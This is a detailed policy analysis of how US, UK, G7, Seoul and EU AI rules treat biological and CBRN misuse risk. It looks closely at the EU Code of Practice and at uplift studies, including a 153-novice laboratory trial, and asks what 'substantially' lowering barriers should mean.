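The Trump administration's most explicit link between AI and biological misuse is in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. Under a separate heading, "Invest in Biosecurity", the plan warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens. Its main recommendation is that institutions with federal research funding use suppliers that screen sequences and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary declarations. It also proposes that suppliers share data about potentially malicious customers, which might help with the problem Esvelt describes of orders split between companies.

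Elsewhere, in a passage on testing frontier models for national security risks, the plan groups biology with chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It therefore names biology separately for remedies specific to DNA and as part of a group for general models. Section 4.4 of Biden's order was similar, with DHS studying CBRN threats and the screening task covering only nucleic acids.

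Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not mention biology, biotechnology, pathogens or CBRN weapons. The order creates a category called a "covered frontier model" and leaves its threshold to a classified process that assesses "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

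Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model gave three examples of serious risk, and the new designation keeps only cyberattacks. The designation would not cover a specialised biological design tool, or a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws.

The gap may be smaller in practice for general-purpose models, because those with the best cyber skills are often among the best at science too. Once the government has access to such a model, the order doesn't forbid officials from testing its knowledge of biology, but it doesn't instruct them to either. The agencies leading the work are responsible for finance, defence and homeland security, and the health department has no formal role. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns that narrow criteria or developers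 who decline to take part could leave gaps in coverage.

| US text | Words for biology | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.4 (October 2023, revoked) | CBRN threats; biosecurity; synthetic nucleic acids | Two studies and a purchasing rule |
| Executive Order 14292 (May 2025) | Biological research; synthetic nucleic acids | New policies on research and screening |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | "Biosecurity" as a heading; biological weapons within a wider group | Recommendations to agencies |
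| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None | Voluntary government access, triggered by cyber capability |
| National screening policy (November 2026) | Synthetic nucleic acids; sequences of concern | Conditions on federal funding |

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Such arrangements can cover biological misuse only as well as the companies' own tests do.

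Some bills in Congress would bring biology back into AI policy directly. One, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would require a study of safeguards against using AI to develop "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and energy-security threats or hazards", according to the Congressional Research Service. Biden's order gave the Department of Energy a similar list for its testing tools.

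## Biology inside CBRN in the EU Code of Practice

US rules on AI and biology have come mostly from presidents and federal agencies, and a new president can withdraw them. The EU's rules rest on a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of the Act's recitals and the Code of Practice both list biology as one of the four CBRN fields, but the Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention it.

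### How the AI Act leads to the Code

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that build on a model.

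Biological misuse easily meets the condition on harm, since the harm only has to be foreseeable and no attack needs to have happened. The condition on capabilities is narrower because the danger must be specific to the most advanced models. Working out why a novice's experiment failed would meet this condition if only the most advanced models can do it, while reciting a textbook method would not if older, weaker models already can. This test resembles uplift, except that the comparison is with weaker AI models instead of web search.

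The value chain condition is awkward for biology, because a pathogen spreads between people. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the dangerous capability, which spreads as other firms build the model into their products. Companies that sign the Code do not have to decide how to read the condition, because they agree to treat CBRN as a systemic risk in every case.

Article 55(1) requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The risks are listed in recital 110 and the Code, not in the article itself. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

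### Wording shared with the G7 and Bletchley texts

Recital 110 refers to what "international approaches have so far identified", and its wording shows that the drafters had the Bletchley Declaration in mind. The list of risks on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page begins with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Declaration. CBRN risks come next, where the Declaration had "biotechnology".

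The CBRN clause closely follows the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, dated 30 October 2023 (AGORA, 2023). Both texts refer to lower barriers to entry for weapons "development, design acquisition, or use", with the same comma missing after "design". The recital's next item, on cyberattacks, contains the ungrammatical phrase "the ways in vulnerability discovery". The G7 version reads "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery", so somebody probably cut too much when shortening the sentence.

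The recital also omits the G7's phrase "including for non-state actors". This makes little legal difference, because the G7 mentioned non-state actors only as an example, but it removes the only indication of who the attacker might be. The later Code refers to "malicious actors", which can include a government.

| | G7 code, 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI adds to the danger | Lower barriers | Lower barriers | Lower barriers or greater impact |
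| Who might cause harm | Non-state actors, as an example | Not specified | Malicious actors |
| Stages | Development, design, acquisition, use | The same four | The same four, plus release and distribution |
| Accidents | Only in a general remark on testing | Not in the CBRN clause | In the entry itself |
| What a developer must do | Give the risk attention "as appropriate" | Nothing directly | Carry out a full risk assessment |

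The last row shows the largest change. The G7 code is voluntary guidance, and a developer that considered CBRN risks for only a few hours could claim to have followed this part of it, whereas a signatory of the EU Code has to produce evidence for a regulator.

### The CBRN entry, phrase by phrase

The CBRN entry is the first of four in Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The other three are loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry has two sentences, given here in order and divided into their parts.

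| Words of the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents." | The general rule, with no mention of who causes the harm |
| "This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors," | More people could attempt an attack |
| "or significantly increasing the potential impact achieved," | An attack could do more damage |
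| "in the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials." | The stages at which a model might help |

The word "accidents" extends the entry beyond biological misuse. For example, a legitimate laboratory might ask a model how to handle a dangerous virus and receive confident but wrong advice about containment. If this led to an infection, the entry would cover it even though nobody intended harm, because the model helped cause the accident. The entry does not cover accidents in which no model played a part.

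The two kinds of help in the second sentence correspond to Sandbrink's distinction between lowering barriers and raising the ceiling of harm. Either is enough, because the sentence joins them with "or". A model that is useless to novices but helps a trained virologist make a pathogen spread faster would count. It would not have matched the CBRN example in Biden's order, which concerned non-experts. It also would not have matched the Seoul ministers' description if the virologist worked for a government.

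The two kinds of help in the entry, lower barriers and greater impact, are not exhaustive, because the glossary's rule that "including" introduces a minimum also covers "includes". A company must examine both and also consider whether its model could enable an attack or accident in some other way.

"Release" and "distribution", the two stages missing from the G7 text, are particularly relevant to biology because someone who has grown a pathogen still has to expose people to it. A model might help with that step alone. The Seoul ministers used a similar phrase, "means of delivery". Because it includes "materials", the entry also covers a person who obtains a toxin or a culture but has not turned it into a weapon. The entry uses "significantly" twice, and the glossary doesn't define it.

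### The list in earlier drafts

The Code went through three drafts before the final text. The European Commission asked for comments on the first through its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which had a section headed "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The experts were therefore asking from the outset which dangers belonged on the list, separately from what companies should do about them.

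The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because the drafters might not have reached them yet. A CBRN phrase that stayed the same from one draft to the next would therefore not show that the drafters had agreed on it.

The Code's list of four risks was probably in place by the third draft, of March 2025. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document for an imaginary AI developer, is based mainly on that draft and covers the same four risks as the final Code. It lists cyber offence first and CBRN second. This evidence is indirect, because METR also drew on its own survey of company policies and may have chosen the order itself. The order has no legal effect, since the same duties apply to all four risks.

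The duties around the list changed more visibly. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final Code has ten. The third draft also had no key performance indicators (set measures of a company's performance), and the drafters told companies not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead. As a result, the Code requires a company to explain its CBRN assessment at length but sets no score that a model must stay below.

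The G7 listed seven kinds of risk, including bias, threats to democratic values and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The EU Code still includes discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, but it lists them in Appendix 1.1 as examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks. Only the four risks in Appendix 1.4 are compulsory for every signatory.

### What a signatory has to do about CBRN

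For most risks, a signatory first compiles a list of candidates, analyses them and decides which are systemic. It skips this stage for the four specified risks, which include CBRN. A signatory therefore can't drop CBRN at the start by arguing that its model can give little information about weapons, but it can make that argument later, when it has evidence and must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

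In a hypothetical example of the process, a company has trained a model that is much better than its predecessor at explaining why laboratory experiments on viruses fail, but no better at chemistry or physics. The company wants to sell the model in the EU.

The company writes scenarios describing how the danger could become real. One might involve a small group with a single trained biologist who keeps getting stuck. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided that its choice is "appropriate", which the glossary defines in terms of what is suitable and necessary for the purpose.

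To evaluate the risk, the company collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as scientific literature, incident data and interviews with experts. It then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The Code gives question sets, attempts to break the safeguards and studies of human uplift as examples. No single method is compulsory, so the company could omit an uplift study if it could defend its other tests as state of the art and suited to the risk.

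The testers have to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so if those attackers could retrain it or connect it to other software, the testers should be able to do so too. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they would learn little about what a model knows if it refused every question. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days suitable for most evaluations. Independent outside experts must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

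From all this, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may give figures or a rating such as "moderate", so two companies with similar test results could submit estimates that are hard to compare.

The rule on acceptance criteria is stricter for the specified risks, which include CBRN. For these, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, whereas for other risks it may use a different kind of criterion if capability tiers aren't suitable. It must justify the tiers and leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as a possible ability its tests missed or an attacker getting round a safeguard.

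The company still writes the tiers itself, as companies do under the Seoul commitments. But a company whose policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons must also cover radiological and nuclear risks. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, teaching the model to refuse, and giving only vetted users access at first. They have to suit the way the company releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's servers has no effect when people download the model and run it themselves.

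The company must also protect the model from theft. The chapter's standard non-state attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. It isn't clear how this exemption applies to a model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at virology. Signatories are expected to interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the cautious reading is that such a model needs protection.

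The company must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, by the time it launches the model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. It also includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check some of the model's answers. The company normally updates the report every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

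The Code's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches but none for biological attacks. An engineered outbreak could be well advanced before anyone connected it to a conversation with an AI model.

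### Biology and the other three fields

The chapter does not explicitly require a signatory to assess biology separately. The scenarios, tiers and estimates all apply to "each identified systemic risk", and CBRN counts as a single risk, so a signatory can give the AI Office one rating for all of CBRN.

A company can't leave biology out, because the entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. If it tested only chemistry, it would not have assessed the risk described there. Evaluations must also suit the risk, and a test of nuclear physics doesn't measure whether a model can help grow a virus.

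The weak point is how a company combines the results. Suppose it scores a model from 0 to 100 in each field and puts the model in the upper tier if the average is at least 50. The model from the invented case scores 80 in biology and 20 in each of the other three fields, so its average is (80 + 20 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 35 and it stays below the upper tier. If the tier instead depended on the highest score in any field, the model would reach it.

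The chapter doesn't expressly forbid the average, but the company would have to justify it, and the justification would be poor because an attacker needs only one kind of weapon. The AI Office would also see the separate test results in the Model Report and could ask about the 80. Because no rule requires a biological tier, catching a hidden biological risk depends on an official reading those results carefully.

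Some of the smaller rules encourage companies to look at each CBRN field. Evaluation teams need relevant knowledge of the risk, and a relevant PhD is one way for a member to qualify. Read literally, that rule would let a nuclear physicist qualify for CBRN, but a nuclear physicist could hardly judge advice about cell cultures, so a competent team would need several specialists.

An improvement in biology alone can also rule out the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use the exemption for CBRN, a company must show that its new model scores no higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The model in the example is much better than the old one at diagnosing failed virus experiments, so it does not qualify if the company includes a biology benchmark, even if it has barely changed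 in the other three fields.

### A biological design tool under the Commission's guidelines

These duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets "general-purpose". A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The figure happens to match the biological threshold in Biden's order, but here it applies mainly to models that generate language.

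A typical biological design tool passes the compute test but fails the output test. A DNA model such as Evo 2, at about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, is far above 10^23, but it generates genetic sequences. The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason". A string of DNA letters does not let a model hold a conversation, even though computers store genetic sequences as strings of letters and the guidelines count computer code as text.

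The guidelines contain no biological example. The closest is a model of "weather patterns or physical systems" trained with 10^24 operations. The Commission places it out of scope because it generates none of the listed outputs and can do only a narrow set of tasks. The same reasoning would exclude most biological design tools.

A model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and does many distinct tasks well. Someone could argue that a DNA model advertised for medicine, farming and industrial chemistry qualifies, although officials could answer that all three uses rely on the same narrow skill. Conversely, a protein model with a chat window would pass the language test but could still fall outside the rules if it were competent only with proteins. The guidelines exclude a speech transcription model in this way, even though it produces text.

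A design tool that did count as general-purpose would face another test before the safety chapter applied. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities only above 10^25 operations, more than four times what Evo 2 used. Below that level, a model can still qualify on its actual capabilities, or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the model must match the most advanced general-purpose models. A small tool exceptionally good at designing viruses and poor at everything else would fit that standard badly, even if it were more dangerous than a chatbot.

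The Act also covers only some organisations. It applies when someone supplies a model on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it, so it may not cover a university that posts a design tool for other scientists. When the Commission settled on 10^23 operations, it set aside some smaller models because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Universities produce most publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, so this limit affects biology more than most fields.

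Retraining an existing model creates another gap. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a team takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and trains it further on virology papers with 10^23, the team uses about 0.3% of the original compute. It therefore takes on none of a provider's duties, even if the model is now much more useful to an attacker. The original company should have considered such retraining, because its safeguards have to withstand it, but the company cannot predict every dataset that others will use.

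The safety chapter covers design tools indirectly, when a general-purpose model operates them. Samwald and colleagues include access to tools and to other AI models among possible sources of systemic risk, and evaluators must test a model with the tools people are expected to give it. A company that plans to connect its chatbot to protein design software should therefore test the two together, but the software's developer has no obligations to the AI Office.

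A provider can't take a model out of scope by promising not to misuse it or by making it refuse harmful requests. The Commission accepts arguments that a large model lacks high-impact capabilities, but not arguments that existing or planned safeguards remove the risk. Arguments about safeguards belong in the risk assessment.

### Signatories, Meta's refusal and the Commission's powers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which was enough to bind it to the CBRN process. It lost the Code's benefits only for the transparency and copyright chapters, which it did not sign.

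Meta refused to sign the Code, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but the Act still applies to it. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 requires it to assess the risks. Recital 110 mentions CBRN, so it would be hard to argue that these risks exclude it. But the compulsory list, the measurable tiers and the five samples are in the Code, so a company that hasn't signed can propose another method. The European Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it works.

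The AI Office promised that for the first year of the rules, before enforcement began, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully carried out their commitments as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though following the Code can reduce the fine.

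It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers over a company's CBRN assessment. Much of its work in this area would not be public. The AI Office says it prefers to cooperate informally with companies, starting while they are still training a model, and it has to protect trade secrets and information that bears on public safety. A company might strengthen its biological safeguards after talking privately with officials, without either side announcing it.

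## How much help with a biological weapon counts

The EU Code requires companies to consider whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers to a CBRN attack, but it gives no number for "significantly", and the other documents are no more exact. Some qualifying word is necessary because almost any source of information helps a little. A public library, for example, makes it slightly easier to learn microbiology, but no government would call that a weapons risk.

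### The phrases compared

| Text | Degree of help | Who gets the help | Stages | Covers skilled people? | Covers governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper | "lower the barriers to entry" | "less sophisticated threat actors" | Not specified | No | Unlikely |
| US order, definition | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "non-experts" | Design, synthesis, acquisition, use | No | Only if they use non-experts |
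| US order, reporting duty | "lowering the barrier to entry" | "non-state actors" | Development, acquisition, use | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers | "meaningfully assist" | "non-state actors" | Development, production, acquisition, use, delivery | Yes | No |
| EU Code | "significantly" lowering barriers or increasing impact | "malicious actors" | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, use | Yes | Yes |

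The last two columns describe only the quoted phrases. In the US definition, for instance, the phrase is an example, so a model that helped experts might qualify on other grounds.

The British phrase comes from the paper's introduction to misuse in general, so it also covers cyberattacks and disinformation. There the UK government wrote that frontier AI "will almost certainly continue to lower" the barriers. "Almost certainly" expresses how confident officials were that the barriers would fall, and on the scale in Annex B it would mean a probability of at least 95%. It doesn't indicate how far the barriers would fall, and the change could be too small to matter.

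The reporting duty in the US order includes no word for how much a model must lower the barrier to biological weapons. A company that had tested for this had to report the result even if the effect was tiny. That is reasonable for a reporting rule because it leaves the judgement to the government. The text in the Federal Register uses "substantially" a second time in section 4.4, about how far AI could increase the risk of misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. Lowering a barrier doesn't necessarily raise the risk by the same amount. If a task becomes twice as easy but nobody wants to do it, the risk hardly changes.

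The Seoul ministers wrote of assisting people "in advancing" a weapon's development, production, acquisition or use, and the UK Government repeated the phrase in its notes to journalists. A model can assist a competent group, perhaps meaningfully, by saving it three months of work, without lowering a barrier if the group would have succeeded anyway. Help that takes a group halfway to a weapon could also count, because "advancing" doesn't require a finished one.

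### Compared with what?

A barrier can only be lower relative to an earlier time or another tool, but none of the phrases specifies a baseline. The UK paper's biology entry raised web search as the obvious comparison, and the definition of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act suggests a comparison with weaker AI models. The US and Seoul phrases don't indicate any particular baseline.

How much help an AI model seems to give can depend on what it is compared with. In an invented example, 2 novices in 100 can finish a laboratory task with textbooks, 10 with the internet, 11 with last year's AI model and 13 with this year's. The success rate with the new model is 6.5 times the rate with textbooks, 1.3 times the rate with the internet and about 1.2 times the rate with the previous model. A company that always compares a new model with the previous one could report a small change every year while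 the total change grew large.

The order had commissioned a report on models whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in that report that it lacked sufficient evidence on the models' "marginal risks" to justify restrictions. Marginal risks are those the models add to what exists without them, so assessing them requires a baseline. The report covered dual-use foundation models in general, and its conclusion is not a finding about biology.

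Safeguards raise a similar problem, because a model that refuses dangerous questions gives less help than the same model without safeguards. The Seoul ministers wanted capabilities assessed "in context and without appropriate mitigations", and the US definition also disregards safeguards. An experiment relevant to either text should therefore use models with their safeguards switched off.

### The first comparisons with the internet

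In October 2023, UK officials could find no study that controlled for web search. Two such studies appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research organisation RAND, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI gave written questions to 50 biology experts and 50 students, and let half of each group use GPT-4 as well as the internet. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

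These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and a written plan shows little about whether its author could carry it out. But the experts in OpenAI's study appeared to gain more than the students, while the British phrase and the US definition's example are both about people without expertise.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of how well people could do hands-on laboratory work. Participants were assigned at random, so the groups should have differed only in their access to AI. The trial lasted eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

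The 153 participants were novices at laboratory work, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were not representative of the public, since 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. All of them had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. They then worked alone and were given goals but no protocols or teacher.

In the trial, 76 people could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore meets the Seoul ministers' condition about mitigations reasonably well, and it uses the baseline UK officials had asked for.

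The five tasks together represent reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the work began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

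| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only by one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

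Cell culture is the only task with some sign of a real benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time among all participants, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The figure is 2.5% among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison leaves out 25 participants. The researchers tested several tasks, which makes it more likely that one would show a large gap by chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

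The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

To get more out of the data, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They did this after the fact, so it carries less weight than the registered measure. The model estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. (The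 upper limit of 2.62 is the same as for the core sequence by coincidence.)

The same model directly estimated the ratio for finishing the whole core sequence of three tasks at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate draws on how people did in those three tasks, and in one of them, assembling DNA, fewer people finished with AI than without it. Cubing 1.42 would therefore wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing all three.

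The AI group's advantage was more consistent for partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. In a further model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task.

### Why strong models helped so little

The researchers chose the models because they had done well on biology tests. The participants' records suggest several reasons why this did not carry over into finished work. People could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but to assemble DNA they needed the model to analyse sequences and recommend materials, which it often did incorrectly. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

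An expert might have caught such mistakes. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas specialists write the questions in the standard biology tests.

Practical skill was another obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less. People without it became more convinced that it would have helped, presumably because they imagined a better assistant than the one the other group had.

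The amount participants used the models did not predict their success in cell culture, although use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens. The researchers suggest that participants may have needed more training in how to get good answers. If so, the trial underestimates what novices with more practice at using the models could do.

### Whether the effect is "substantial"

The answer depends on the word's meaning, which the documents don't define. The table applies four possible rules, none of them from an official text, to the same trial.

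| Possible rule | Result |
|---|---|
| AI raises success on a typical task at all | Probably met (85.5% probability) |
| AI at least doubles success on a typical task | Undecided: the best estimate is 1.42, but the interval extends beyond 2 |
| At least 10 more novices in 100 complete the core sequence | Not met: 1.4 fewer in 100 did |
| AI helps novices get further through the work | Probably met (81–96% probability, depending on the task) |

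On an ordinary reading, the American wording, "substantially lowering the barrier" for non-experts, seems closer to the second or third rule, and the trial does not show that either is met. The Seoul wording, "meaningfully assist" in "advancing" a weapon's production, is closer to the fourth. A government using the Seoul wording could therefore reasonably treat these models as more worrying than one using the American wording, on the same evidence.

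"Barrier of entry" could also support a stricter view of the models. More people in the AI group started the tasks and completed the early steps, so AI lowered the barrier if the term means whatever stops someone from beginning. But a weapon requires someone to finish, so this reading would count much help that never results in a weapon.

Even a ratio of 1.4 is arguably substantial, because the possible harm is so large. Suppose a novice group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths per attempt is 100. Multiplying the chance by 1.42 raises that to 142, so the AI model adds 42 expected deaths per attempt. These figures are invented to illustrate the point, and the trial did not measure anything close to the probability of an epidemic.

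This argument is too broad. By the same reasoning, a good video site would count as a substantial risk, since the participants found YouTube more useful than any model. The criterion needs a limit that accounts for a tool's enormous legitimate use, and a word like "substantially" at least implies one. A number would be better, although it would be meaningless without a stated task, baseline and group of users.

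### Written plans and the burden of proof

Written tests show a much larger effect. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also found that leading models were better than PhD-level experts at diagnosing failed experiments.

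This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, because writing a feasible plan is only part of what a novice has to do. If planning were the main obstacle, though, a fivefold improvement in plans should have led to more finished work than the trial found. More likely, many people with a good plan fail at the lab work. The two studies also differed in their models, participants and tasks, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to manual skill alone.

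A company could conclude from written tests alone that its model gives substantial help, but from the trial alone that it does not. The EU Code accepts both question sets and studies of human uplift. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The trial has strong internal validity because random assignment and blind assessment make the comparison between its two groups fair. Its external validity, or how far the result applies outside the experiment, is weaker.

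The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published earlier in February than the trial, reviews existing evidence and was written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. It notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues cite the report, among other works, when they say that too little research has examined whether good test scores lead to better laboratory work.

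The trial neither showed nor ruled out that AI doubles a novice's success. A developer therefore has to add safeguards if the standard is "could not rule out", but can wait if the standard is "has shown". None of the phrases specifies who should bear this uncertainty, and in practice that may matter more than whether the adverb is "substantially" or "meaningfully".

The EU Code comes closest to an answer. One of its recitals gives the precautionary principle an important role when scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The Code also requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory that cited the trial as proof of safety would have to explain why an interval reaching 2.62 left enough margin.

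### Later models, skilled users and untested stages

The AI group started with models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available after that. Developers have released several generations of models since. Anthropic judged that one newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the assessment was not a randomised trial.

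Newer models might remove only some obstacles. Better models, or models connected to specialist software, should give wrong DNA sequences less often. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology system that appeared after the trial, as one that reduces such errors. Poor manual technique is harder to correct with text. UK officials noted in 2023 that some people expected images and video to make laboratory instructions easier to follow, and the popularity of YouTube in the trial fits that expectation. Software that runs laboratory equipment automatically could matter even more, because the novice would no longer have to do the work by hand.

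The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models. The EU Code makes it hard for a signatory to use it that way for long. According to the European Commission, companies should consider research trends when they identify risks, and must estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. A result from the summer of 2025 is a useful starting point for that estimate, but somebody would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out how fast the effect is growing.

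The trial also does not represent everyone the documents cover. Its participants match the American "non-experts" well and the British "less sophisticated threat actors" fairly well. But they worked alone for eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, so they poorly represent an organised group of "non-state actors" or a government programme.

Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The OpenAI study found weak evidence of this, and Hong and colleagues contrast their own result with demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster. If this is right, the two phrases that refer only to unskilled people focus on the group that AI helps least. There is still good reason to focus on novices, because far more people lack the skill than have it, so a small improvement among them could add more potential attackers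 than a large one among experts.

Most stages in the comparison table also remain untested. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial tested acquisition only by whether people could pick the right items from a list. Participants did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project. They also did not design anything new, and the experiment did not cover release or delivery.

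The EU's second criterion, a significant increase in the impact of an attack, is the hardest to test. Researchers can count how many students succeed in growing a harmless virus, but they cannot ethically ask a virologist to make a pathogen more dangerous, with and without AI, and compare the results. Even if the wording becomes more precise, companies and regulators will have to assess this criterion using indirect evidence, such as expert judgement and tests with harmless substitutes.

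## Arguments for listing biology separately, inside CBRN, or not at all

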